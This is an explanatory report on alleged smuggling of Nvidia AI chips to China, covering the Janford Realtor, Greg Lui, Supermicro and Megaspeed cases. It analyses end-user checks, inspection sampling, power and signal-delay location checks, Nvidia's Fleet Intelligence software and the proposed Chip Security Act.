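
### Janford Realtor and Greg Lui

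In November 2025, prosecutors charged four people over purchases made through Janford Realtor, the Florida front company, in a case involving fewer chips than Hao Global's. Maruccia, in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, reports allegations that the group shipped at least 50 H200s, several batches of H100s and ten HP supercomputers. Prosecutors said Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

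Janford was a property company with no property business, so its orders for AI chips should have failed a basic plausibility check. But prosecutors also charged one of its vendors, an Alabama man whose company allegedly received $2 million from Janford. If the charges are right, better questions would not have helped with his sales, because he was the one supposed to ask them and he already knew the answers.

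The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui, a California computer dealer, on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he and others gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, to which such servers could then be exported without a licence, and sent the servers on to China. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes an order for 27 H100 servers at about $7.6 million. A packing list showed the servers going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. According to the indictment, one of Lui's associates emailed a Malaysian official soon afterwards to say that all 27 had gone to China.

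If the allegation is correct, the packing list was accurate about the first journey. An analyst who compared American export records with Malaysian import records might have found that all 27 servers matched and taken that as confirmation of the end user. The payments would have been more revealing. Prosecutors say Lui's company received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia, and shipping companies don't normally buy AI servers for their own use.

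| | Hao Global | Janford Realtor | Greg Lui |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of the account | Guilty pleas by owner and company | Charges against four people | Charges against one person |
| Goods | 7,032 chips ordered, $160.8 million | At least 50 H200s, plus H100s and ten supercomputers | Servers worth more than $300 million |
| Location of declared end user | United States, later Thailand | Malaysia and Thailand | Malaysia and Singapore |
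| Payments that prosecutors traced | More than $50 million from China | Nearly $4 million from China | More than $176 million from Malaysian shipping companies |

### When four records agree

Even honest companies lose information when they pass it on. Suppose a buyer gives the end user's name to a reseller, who gives it to a distributor, who gives it to a server maker, who gives it to Nvidia. If each of these four hand-overs is accurate 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the share of names that arrive intact is

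0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Of 1,000 names, about 815 reach Nvidia correctly. The other 185 are wrong because someone misspelt a company, kept an old address or confused a parent with its subsidiary. An analyst can correct many of these errors by comparing the companies' records and checking wherever a name differs from one to the next.

This calculation is misleading when the buyer lies about the end user. If every later company copies the false name perfectly, each hand-over is 100% accurate, but the reseller, the distributor, the server maker and Nvidia all have the same false name on file. More careful copying would not fix this.

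The number of matching records therefore matters much less than how many companies checked the name for themselves. Suppose that 5% of the names are false from the start. If the later companies only copy, a name that appears in four matching records still has a 5% chance of being false. Now suppose that each company makes its own check, which catches half of the false names and never rejects a true one. One false name in 16 survives all four checks (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), and the chance that a name which has passed them is false becomes

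(0.05 ÷ 16) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.3%

That is about one in 300 instead of one in 20, but only if the checks are independent. If all four companies consult the same website or register, they will tend to miss the same lies, and the second, third and fourth checks will add very little.

A seller's own staff can also supply a false end-user name. In the Supermicro case, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that insiders helped prepare records naming an intermediary as the end user so that their employer would approve the sales.

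### The price of another question

Asking a buyer another question takes staff time and delays the order, and the buyer may go to a rival who asks less. A seller who refuses a doubtful customer loses the whole profit on the sale. Most of the benefit of these checks goes to other people, and the government doesn't pay sellers for the answers it wants.

Resellers also have an honest reason to withhold a customer's name, because a distributor who learns it could sell to that customer directly next time. The customer, too, may not want competitors to know how much computing power it is buying. A reseller's refusal to name its customer is therefore weak evidence of diversion, but a seller who accepts the refusal does not know where the chips are going.

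The law gives sellers only limited reason to ask who the end user is. US export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that something is true, and officials can infer that awareness when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. Under BIS guidance, sellers should look into warning signs, but if there are none and no specific rule requires more, they may generally rely on what the customer says. A sale inside the United States, such as Lenovo's to Hao Global, needs no export licence, so the seller's liability generally depends on whether it knew that an unlawful export would follow.

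A simple calculation shows when it pays a seller to find out. Suppose a server maker earns a 10% profit on an order, and the buyer intends to divert the goods. The maximum civil penalty for a large export violation is generally twice the value of the transaction. On the $55.6 million order, the profit would be $5.6 million and the maximum penalty $111 million. If q is the chance that the seller has to pay that penalty, the seller loses money on the diverted sale when

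q × 200% > 10%, or q > 5%

If q is below 5%, a seller who cared only about money would do better not to know. The threshold is higher if the profit margin is larger or the penalty is below the maximum. This calculation leaves out prison, legal costs and lost reputation, all of which make asking more attractive. But q is probably lower for a seller who never asked, as long as nobody can show that it avoided the facts on purpose.

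Nobody knows the real value of q for AI chips. Large companies have paid penalties for other export violations. Morrison Foerster cites a July 2025 settlement in which an American provider of chip-design software faced a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures. But the AI chip cases have so far mostly concerned individuals and small companies. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the Supermicro indictment, according to EconoTimes.

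### Did sellers ignore the signs?

Critics say the large sellers had enough information to be suspicious and chose to keep selling. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, which carries a New York Times investigation from December 2026, reports that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work in its global trade compliance team. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in its October quarter, or about $3 billion for each person on that team. The investigation also found that since 2022 Nvidia had spent more on lobbying in Washington than on expanding the team.

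These figures show how little Nvidia invested in checking, but a small team can still do good work, and server makers do part of the checking themselves. Shipping records provide stronger evidence. They show more than $800 million of technology containing Nvidia chips going to Megaspeed after Nvidia says it had put the company on its block list. Nvidia had already reached its own conclusion about Megaspeed, so it didn't need to discover a warning sign. The records don't show how much of the equipment Nvidia sold directly and how much came through other companies.

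In the spring of 2025, four Nvidia executives described the company's checks to Gregory Allen, then a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They said Nvidia looked at where its customers were incorporated, who was backing them, whether they had Chinese owners and whether they had enough power for the chips. Allen says the executives claimed these checks made smuggling impossible. By then, Hsu's first 60 boards had gone to Hong Kong. Nvidia's checks on its own customers would not have covered Hsu, because he bought from Lenovo.

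The sellers' best reply is that they can't detect a determined liar. Lenovo told The Wire China that the Hao Global order was a standard domestic sale to a customer who had falsified his identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Nvidia says that it sells mainly to well-known partners who help ensure that sales comply with the rules, and that it doesn't support or repair restricted products. Investigators also have reasons not to tell sellers what they know. When BIS agents removed chips from a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, they let the suspects believe that thieves had taken the chips, and a warning to suppliers might have spoiled the operation.

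Lenovo's reply has some merit, but it doesn't mention the dormant company or the vacant offices. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told The Wire China that Nvidia isn't really to blame if a server builder fails to do its checks, and asked whether Lenovo should have done better checks. On the published facts, it probably should have, although failing to visit an office is very different from knowing about a crime.

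Nvidia's trust in well-known partners looks less justified. Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility* relays a Bloomberg report that 22 servers Dell sold to Aperia, a Singapore cloud company and official Nvidia partner, ended up with a company in Shanghai. Bloomberg checked the serial numbers with someone familiar with the sale, but it remains unclear how the servers reached Shanghai. Dell says it stopped all sales to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion. Singapore has charged Aperia's chief executive with defrauding server suppliers, a charge that treats the sellers as victims. He has pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

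Maruccia reports that an Nvidia spokesman said the company's export control system tracks all transactions in its chips, including resales of older ones. If that paraphrase is accurate, the claim is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's acknowledgement that there is a gray market in its products.

Some analysts put more of the blame on the government. Daniel Newman, who runs the technology research firm Futurum Group, told the New York Times that Nvidia was making its best efforts in an industry where "checking the box was sufficient", and that regulators should say exactly what they want. His complaint is fair, given that the rules changed several times, but it is less persuasive as a defence of sales to a company on the seller's own block list.

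Nvidia's later vetting suggests that sellers could have learned more than they did. Soha's *Chip AI vẫn tuồn vào Trung Quốc suốt nhiều năm*, a Vietnamese report that relays Financial Times reporting, describes a stricter process that Nvidia introduced for Asian customers in 2026. Nvidia staff visited data centres, verified contracts and interviewed end users, and the US Commerce Department took part. More than half of Nvidia's previous Asian customers dropped off the approved list, although they could fix the problems and apply again.

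Some customers in that half may have had poor records or refused an inspection without being smugglers, and the number of customers is a poor guide to the number of chips. Industry sources told the Financial Times that the stricter checks had caused a severe shortage of AI chips in China, which would suggest that the old process had let many through. But the sources are anonymous, and Beijing was restricting legal purchases at the same time, which could also have contributed to the shortage. Still, Nvidia obtained the new information by visiting the site and speaking to the user, both of which it could have done earlier.

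In November 2026, the Commerce Department moved part of the decision from sellers to officials. EconoTimes reports that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil will need licences unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Under such a rule, a seller could no longer send servers to a supposed Malaysian customer based only on an end-user statement. The rule would not have covered Hao Global's first order, because one company in the United States sold the 60 boards to another and the declared end user was also American.

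## Checking that servers are at the reported site

An end-user statement normally gives an address, which officials can check without relying on anyone in the sales chain. Inspectors can visit the site and look for the servers, and a power company can confirm whether the building has enough electricity to run them. Once the servers are running and online, the time their chips take to respond to a signal also limits how far they can be from the sender. These checks use different evidence, so a deception that defeats one may not defeat the others.

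### The Supermicro case

Supermicro, a server maker in California, sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to divert such servers to China without a licence: Wally Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Most of what follows is still an allegation, taken from the summary of the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

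Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang directed executives at the Southeast Asian company to place the orders. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to the buyer, which had a logistics company repack them and send them to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the company's purchases. The only dated figure prosecutors give for diverted servers is at least $510 million worth sent to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $300,000 per server, that would be about 1,700 servers containing 13,600 chips. The two sums are easy to confuse, and AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports* describes the full $2.5 billion as having been moved.

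Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1". Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, identified it as OBON Corp of Bangkok and reported that the Chinese technology company Alibaba was among the final customers. Quartz notes that the indictment names neither company and that US authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with OBON or Supermicro and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Reporters couldn't reach OBON, and the only phone number on its website had been disconnected, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report.

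Supermicro's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, and the Commerce Department inspected it that December. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China, so both times the inspectors were shown substitutes, which numbered in the thousands and didn't work. According to KEYT's report on the indictment, one Supermicro auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment the buyer had paid for, and received photographs and videos from Sun instead of inspecting the stock. An audit record based on those pictures would have listed missing servers as present.

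The Justice Department's announcement doesn't identify what first alerted investigators, and most of the evidence it describes comes from outside the inspections. Surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker preparing the substitutes, and encrypted messages covered the quantities to order, the destinations in China and ways to keep Supermicro's compliance team from finding out. A lawyer or analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said that the compliance team had apparently not detected the scheme. The December display may not have fooled the government's inspectors, however. Prosecutors describe it only as an attempt to pass the inspection, and they brought charges three months later, so officials may already have been suspicious when they arrived.

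Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that his four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang has not appeared in court. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, which relays the Taipei Times, gives 8 September 2027 as Sun's sentencing date. It also reports that, after an independent review in August, Supermicro said its current senior managers had not known about the alleged scheme.

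In a separate case, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August, including two from Supermicro and one from Nvidia, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

### How many servers to check

An inspector who visits a site with 10,000 servers can't examine them all, but a fairly small random sample is enough to detect a large gap. If a share m of the servers is missing, and the inspector looks for n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is

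1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

If 5% of the servers are missing, an inspector who checks 59 at random has just over a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The size of the stock hardly matters once it is large, so 59 checks are enough for 5,000 servers or for 50,000. A small stock needs somewhat fewer checks. If five servers are missing from a stock of 100, the inspector needs 45 checks to reach a 95% chance.

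This calculation assumes that the inspector always notices a missing server. If 5% of servers are missing but substitutes have replaced them, and the inspector recognises a substitute only one time in five, the inspector needs 299 checks. That is the same number needed when 1% of servers are missing and there are no substitutes.

| Share of servers missing | Checks needed if every gap is noticed | Checks needed if one substitute in five is recognised |
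|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 29 |
| 20% | 14 | 74 |
| 5% | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |

All of these figures are for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server. They don't measure how many are missing, and some may be missing even if every check is passed. After 59 checks without a problem, an inspector can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the stock is gone, but in a stock of 10,000 servers, that could still be nearly 500 servers, or about 4,000 chips.

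The figures in the right-hand column are also optimistic, because they assume that each substitute gives the inspector a new, independent chance to notice something wrong. If every server has been replaced and each check has a one-in-five chance of exposing a substitute, 14 checks are enough under that assumption. But an inspector who accepts one substitute will probably accept the next, which looks just like it. In that case, a better test of each server helps much more than a larger sample.

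The calculation fails if the inspected company chooses the sample. A company missing 500 of its 10,000 servers can show the inspector 59, 299 or all 9,500 of the others without revealing that any are missing. The Supermicro auditor who accepted photographs had the same problem, because Sun decided what was in them.

### What an inspector needs

To choose the sample, the inspector needs a list of the servers that should be at the site, from someone other than its operator. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, explain that BIS has only part of such a list. Its licence applications and export filings show the total ever shipped to a buyer, but not what is at the site today. BIS requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in its "validated end user" programme, which approves certain sites in advance. Its general record-keeping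 rules don't require inventory logs.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm who is showing them around, examine the labels and serial numbers, and check that the equipment works. Because serial numbers can be forged, they suggest using them only to screen servers, and then verifying a powered-on chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it. The alleged substitutes at the Southeast Asian warehouse didn't work, so they would have failed that test. To run it in a warehouse, an inspector has to unpack a server and find enough electricity to power it, which is slow but feasible for a sample of 59.

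Visits are expensive, and BIS has a small budget, so Avellar and Grunewald also consider inspections by video. An official can direct the site's staff to particular racks or ask them to do something unexpected on camera, which makes it harder to use a prepared recording. Avellar and Grunewald rate video inspections as less effective than visits, partly because AI can now generate convincing live video. Still, a live tour directed by an official would have been better than the pictures Sun sent.

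They also propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. This solves two of the problems above, since officials choose the sample and can test each chip in their own laboratory. The short deadline makes it likely that the chips were in the country when the request arrived.

The burden on honest owners would probably be small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American computing centre, which had to replace about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 80,000 chips would already replace about 360 a year, and 59 returns would add about a sixth to that work. The main obstacle is that BIS would need a registry of who owns each chip, and foreign resellers would have to keep it up to date.

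An inspection of a declared site also can't reveal an undeclared one. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections focused on particular facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, an inspector may find that 500 AI servers are missing from a site in Thailand without learning where they are.

### Checking the power supply

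A server with eight AI chips draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load, depending on the model. If the Southeast Asian company paid $250,000 per server, its $2.5 billion would have bought 10,000 of them. Running them all would take

10,000 × 10 kW = 100 MW, up to 10,000 × 14 kW = 140 MW

before cooling, or about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes use on average. Cooling and other equipment might add another 30%. If the servers cost $350,000 each, there would be about 7,100 of them, and they would need 71 to 100 megawatts. Either way, the company would need a very large data centre, with a substation and a long-term agreement with the power company.

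The same calculation gives the maximum number of servers that a site can run. If a building can supply 20 megawatts to its computers, it can run 2,000 servers at 10 kilowatts each. Servers seldom draw their maximum power, however, and at 7 kilowatts each the limit rises to about 2,900. A company that reports 2,500 servers in that building may therefore be telling the truth, but one that reports 10,000 is not running them all there.

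BIS lists a shortage of power as a warning sign for sellers, and it can help inspectors too. Avellar and Grunewald point out that even without an exact list of the chips, an inspector can identify a likely violation if a company has bought a very large number and its building can't house them. The evidence can be public, because it is hard to hide that a 100-megawatt data centre is missing. In OBON's case, an analyst could have started with the data centre that OBON promoted when it launched Siam AI, a Thai cloud provider, in May 2024. Siam AI says it imports chips for its own use and follows US export rules.

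A seller can reply that start-ups often don't have a data centre when they place their first order. Chips can be hard to get and power connections can take years, so it can make sense to order both at the same time and store the chips if they arrive first. This is a reasonable explanation for storing a few hundred servers for a few months, but a much less convincing one for storing $2.5 billion worth. If servers lose their value evenly over five years, that many would lose $500 million in value for each year in storage. A real start-up should also be able to show an agreement with a power company, a building permit or a lease, which an official can confirm with whoever issued it.

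This check is harder to apply to stored servers, because servers in boxes use no electricity. Prosecutors say the Southeast Asian company claimed to be storing its servers in the places where inspectors saw the substitutes. A small power supply there would have been consistent with that claim. Asking where and when the company planned to run the servers would have been more useful.

If a site has enough power, an official can ask for its monthly meter readings, because a site with a 140-megawatt connection may be using only 30 megawatts. But even a high reading could come from older servers, another customer's machines or a cryptocurrency mine.

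### Timing a signal

A chip that is running and online can provide evidence of its own location. An official or the chip maker sets up a "landmark" server at a known place, which sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so

d ≤ 100 × t

where d is the distance in kilometres and t is the reply time in milliseconds. Suppose a company reports that a chip is in Bangkok, and a landmark there gets a reply in 3 milliseconds. The chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, so it is in Thailand or near its borders. The nearest part of China is roughly 800 kilometres from Bangkok.

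A slow reply is harder to interpret. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 1,200 kilometres away, a range that includes part of southern China, but it could also be in Bangkok on a poor connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that indirect routes and network congestion make delay a less reliable measure of distance. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. The landmark can reduce this error by sending many messages and using the fastest reply, since congestion only adds delay.

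More landmarks also help, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from the same chip in 18 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,800 kilometres of Singapore. The Chinese mainland and Hainan are both farther away, so the second measurement rules out southern China, which the first did not. Accuracy depends mostly on how close the landmarks are and how direct the network is. The method can often distinguish Thailand from China, but it isn't suited to distinguishing one building from another, and it is weakest for sites close to a border.

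The official also has to know that the right chip answered, since any computer in Bangkok could reply quickly. Modern AI chips solve this with attestation, in which a chip proves its identity using a secret key unique to it. The landmark sends a new random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the landmark verifies the signature. A copied label can't produce a valid signature, and a recording of an old reply fails because the number changes each time. The signature doesn't reliably show where the chip is, so the official needs the delay as well.

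Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version of the method for Nvidia's H100. They estimate that developing the chip's software would cost less than $1 million and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia takes in $12.5 million from data-centre sales in about 15 minutes, so cost is a weak objection. The prototype is good evidence that the chips can do what the method requires, but it doesn't show how many false alarms there would be across thousands of data centres with different networks.

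Avellar and Grunewald warn that someone could interfere with the measurement by adding artificial delays, using unusually fast private connections that make a distant chip seem closer, or attacking the landmarks. They propose more landmarks near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be. An artificial delay can only make a chip look farther away, so an honest operator has no reason to add one, and an official who sees a persistently slow reply can order an inspection.

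The biggest gap is that chips can't reply while they are being shipped or stored. The servers in the Supermicro case were supposedly in storage, so missing replies would not have been suspicious at first. A deadline would make a missing reply more informative. For example, BIS could require owners to explain why any chip hasn't replied within six months of delivery. Some chips will break, but at the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, breakage wouldn't explain thousands that never came online.

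### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips, can do some of this checking. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program that sends data from each server to a cloud service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from this data and from signal delays. Nvidia has told Reuters that it can identify the country a chip is in.

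On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI clouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been voluntary. Nvidia said this would help combat "possible smuggling and diversion", according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The company also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

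TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips so far. That is only about 2% of the four to five million that Nvidia probably sold in the year to January 2026 alone. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar, or given a timetable, according to TecnoAndroid.

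Older chips are also less well protected. Fleet Intelligence works on the generation that includes the H100 and H200, but it offers signed proof of identity only for the two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case listed the H100 and H200 among the restricted chips, along with the B200, a Blackwell chip. The H100 prototype suggests better protection for the older models is technically possible.

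A customer who plans to divert chips is unlikely to install the software on them, so Nvidia would learn only that those chips had never appeared in the system. To use that information, Nvidia needs to know which serial numbers each customer should have, including those of chips sold through Dell, Supermicro or a reseller. Because Nvidia would be checking its own customers, officials would have stronger evidence if they could see the raw replies or run some of the landmarks themselves.

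### Objections to compulsory tracking

In August 2025, Nvidia argued that its chips should have no "kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The statement was mainly about features that let someone disable a chip remotely. The argument against those features is serious, but it is much weaker against a location check that only requires a chip to sign a number. Any added software can have flaws, but Nvidia's customers already run its Fleet Intelligence software, and Nvidia has published the code of the part they install.

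The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, objected in March 2026 that compulsory chip tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports such a requirement, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in this being true and has nothing in writing to support it, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. But two weeks later Nvidia made its own tracking software compulsory for some customers, so his account is plausible. The association's fairest objection is that tracking is "untested", at least on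 a large scale against people trying to evade it.

Nvidia also disputes the need for tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Nvidia said the diversion found by the authorities and the press was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. Known cases are a poor measure of total diversion because they don't include successful smuggling. If the allegations are right, $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks, and the buyer's stock still appeared to be in place at an audit three months later.

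### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks on exported AI chips. Members of Congress from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Chip makers would have to track the location of their advanced chips and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

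The draft bill allows inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chip, Newsroom America reports. If a company can comply by declaring where its chips are, that declaration will be much like an end-user statement, and a buyer such as the one in the Supermicro case could sign it just as easily. Signals would be harder to fake. They may also be the cheapest option, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September 2026, according to Infobae.

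As of 3 December 2026, the bill had not become law. Its supporters want to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress is under pressure to pass. Press reports differ on their progress. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version already contained the act, while Newsroom America wrote two days later that it was only under consideration. Either way, the House and Senate would still have to agree on a final text.

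Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who estimates up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures will pass. That is an informed guess by someone who campaigns on the issue, and it isn't specific to this bill.

The act would let officials locate a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster says that in 2027 he will propose a stricter law requiring each advanced chip to have an operating licence and to verify it before connecting. Nvidia's objection to kill switches would apply much more directly to that proposal than to the act.

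## Comparing imports with installed chips

An inspector who finds 65,200 chips at a company's sites can't tell whether any are missing without knowing how many should be there. The inspector can work that out from records, with the same balance that a shop uses for its stock:

chips that should be there = opening stock + receipts − onward sales − exports − retirements

Receipts are chips that the company bought or imported. Onward sales are chips sold to buyers in the same country, and exports are chips that left the country, whether or not they were sold. Retirements include broken chips returned to the manufacturer. The gap is the number of chips that should be there minus the number found. Renting chips out doesn't change the balance, because they stay where they are.

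Here is one year's balance for an invented cloud company.

| Line of the balance | Chips | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000 | Last year's inspection |
| Plus receipts | 60,000 | Import entries |
| Minus onward sales | 4,000 | Invoices and buyers' receipts |
| Minus exports | 2,000 | Export declarations |
| Minus retirements | 150 | Manufacturer's and recycler's records |
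| Should be there | 73,850 | |
| Found | 65,200 | This year's inspection |
| Gap | 8,650 | |

If the company forgets to report an export, the balance shows a gap even if nothing improper happened. Leaving out a delivery can hide a real loss, because nobody expects to find those chips. Officials should therefore get delivery records from customs or the suppliers, not from the company under inspection.

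They should also draw up a separate balance for each chip model, because otherwise a company could hide the diversion of 1,000 B200s by buying 1,000 old A100s.

### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

The best-known comparison concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to Thairath Online, which relays a Bloomberg investigation from December 2025, Malaysian and Indonesian customs data show that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation. Epoch AI quotes Bloomberg as reporting that Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips.

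Megaspeed was new, so its opening stock was presumably zero. Nobody has published figures for its onward sales, exports or retirements. With zeros in those lines, the balance is

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000

or 37% of the imports. The zeros only mean that the figures are missing, so the 50,000 is a number of unexplained chips and may include some that Megaspeed disposed of lawfully.

Bloomberg later described the gap differently. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia intervened in US probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling*, which carries a Bloomberg report from November 2026, says that Nvidia's figures for the US government left out 50,000 of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners. If so, Nvidia may have checked a list of only about 86,000 chips and found them all. It told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be, which could have been true of an incomplete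 list. Nvidia might well have had an incomplete list, since its own books don't show where server makers' sales go. Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's suppliers appear to have been Nvidia itself and a server maker called Aivres.

Nvidia's count of 86,000 is also uncertain. The company said it had visited 12 facilities belonging to eight data-centre operators, but two of those operators told Bloomberg they didn't have Megaspeed's hardware. If they are right and Nvidia's count included chips at their sites, the gap is larger than 50,000.

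### Innocent explanations

A gap between imports and installed chips can arise without diversion, and there is usually a document that would confirm or rule out each innocent explanation.

| Explanation | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Chips were in transit at the time of the count | Freight records and a dated delivery receipt |
| Chips were in storage | Warehouse stock list with serial numbers, confirmed by a visit |
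| Chips were on site but not installed | Installation log showing when each server first ran |
| Owner sold them in the same country | Invoice, payment record and the buyer's own stock list |
| Owner exported them lawfully | Export permit and the import entry in the next country |
| Chips failed or the owner retired them | Manufacturer's return record or recycler's certificate |
| The two records used different units | Server maker's list matching chips to servers |

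Chips in transit could explain much of Megaspeed's gap. Malaysian records show that the company imported at least 17,544 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced AI chips, in November 2025. Nvidia had declared its inventory complete by the middle of that month. If the 136,000 includes this shipment and the 86,000 doesn't, the two figures cover different periods. Without the shipment, the gap falls to about 32,500 chips, or 27% of the remaining imports.

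After Bloomberg asked about the gap, Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had checked additional Megaspeed warehouses and found the missing hardware stored there. It declined to say how many chips it had found. Storage may fully explain the gap, but nobody outside Nvidia can check that without a number. Megaspeed's largest landlord has since dropped it as a tenant, so a new count would also have to trace where that equipment went.

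A lawful sale abroad looks less likely, at least for recent exports from Malaysia. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export advanced American AI chips from the country. The Malaysian trade ministry says it never gave one to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. The ministry's statement doesn't rule out exports before July 2025 or sales to other companies inside Malaysia.

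Counting in different units can produce very large gaps between records. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack contains 72 AI chips in 18 trays, along with 36 ordinary processors, and each AI chip consists of two pieces of silicon. Depending on what is counted, one rack could appear in a record as 1, 18, 72, 108 or 144 units. State of AI Report's *Compute Index*, which tallies AI chips by owner, uses 72. Suppose all of Megaspeed's hardware were racks like this, and the customs data included the ordinary processors while Nvidia's count did not. The 86,000 chips Nvidia found would then appear as 129,000 in the customs data, which would explain most of the gap.

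The declared value makes this explanation unlikely. Megaspeed's $4.6 billion of imports averages $33,800 per chip if there were 136,000 chips. With only 86,000, the average would be about $53,500, more than the roughly $44,900 that each GB300 was worth. The $4.6 billion may include some networking equipment, so the test isn't conclusive, but the customs count seems roughly right.

Replacement parts can also distort the comparison, because each replacement chip adds one to receipts and the broken chip must then be subtracted. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that, according to an Nvidia spokesman, the Commerce Department has let Nvidia send Megaspeed parts and replacements since sales to Megaspeed were blocked in June 2025. Those can't account for the November shipment. At the American computing centre's failure rate of 0.45% a year,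 17,544 replacements would cover a year of failures among nearly four million chips. A server maker may have supplied the GB300s from stock it already held.

### What the companies and officials say

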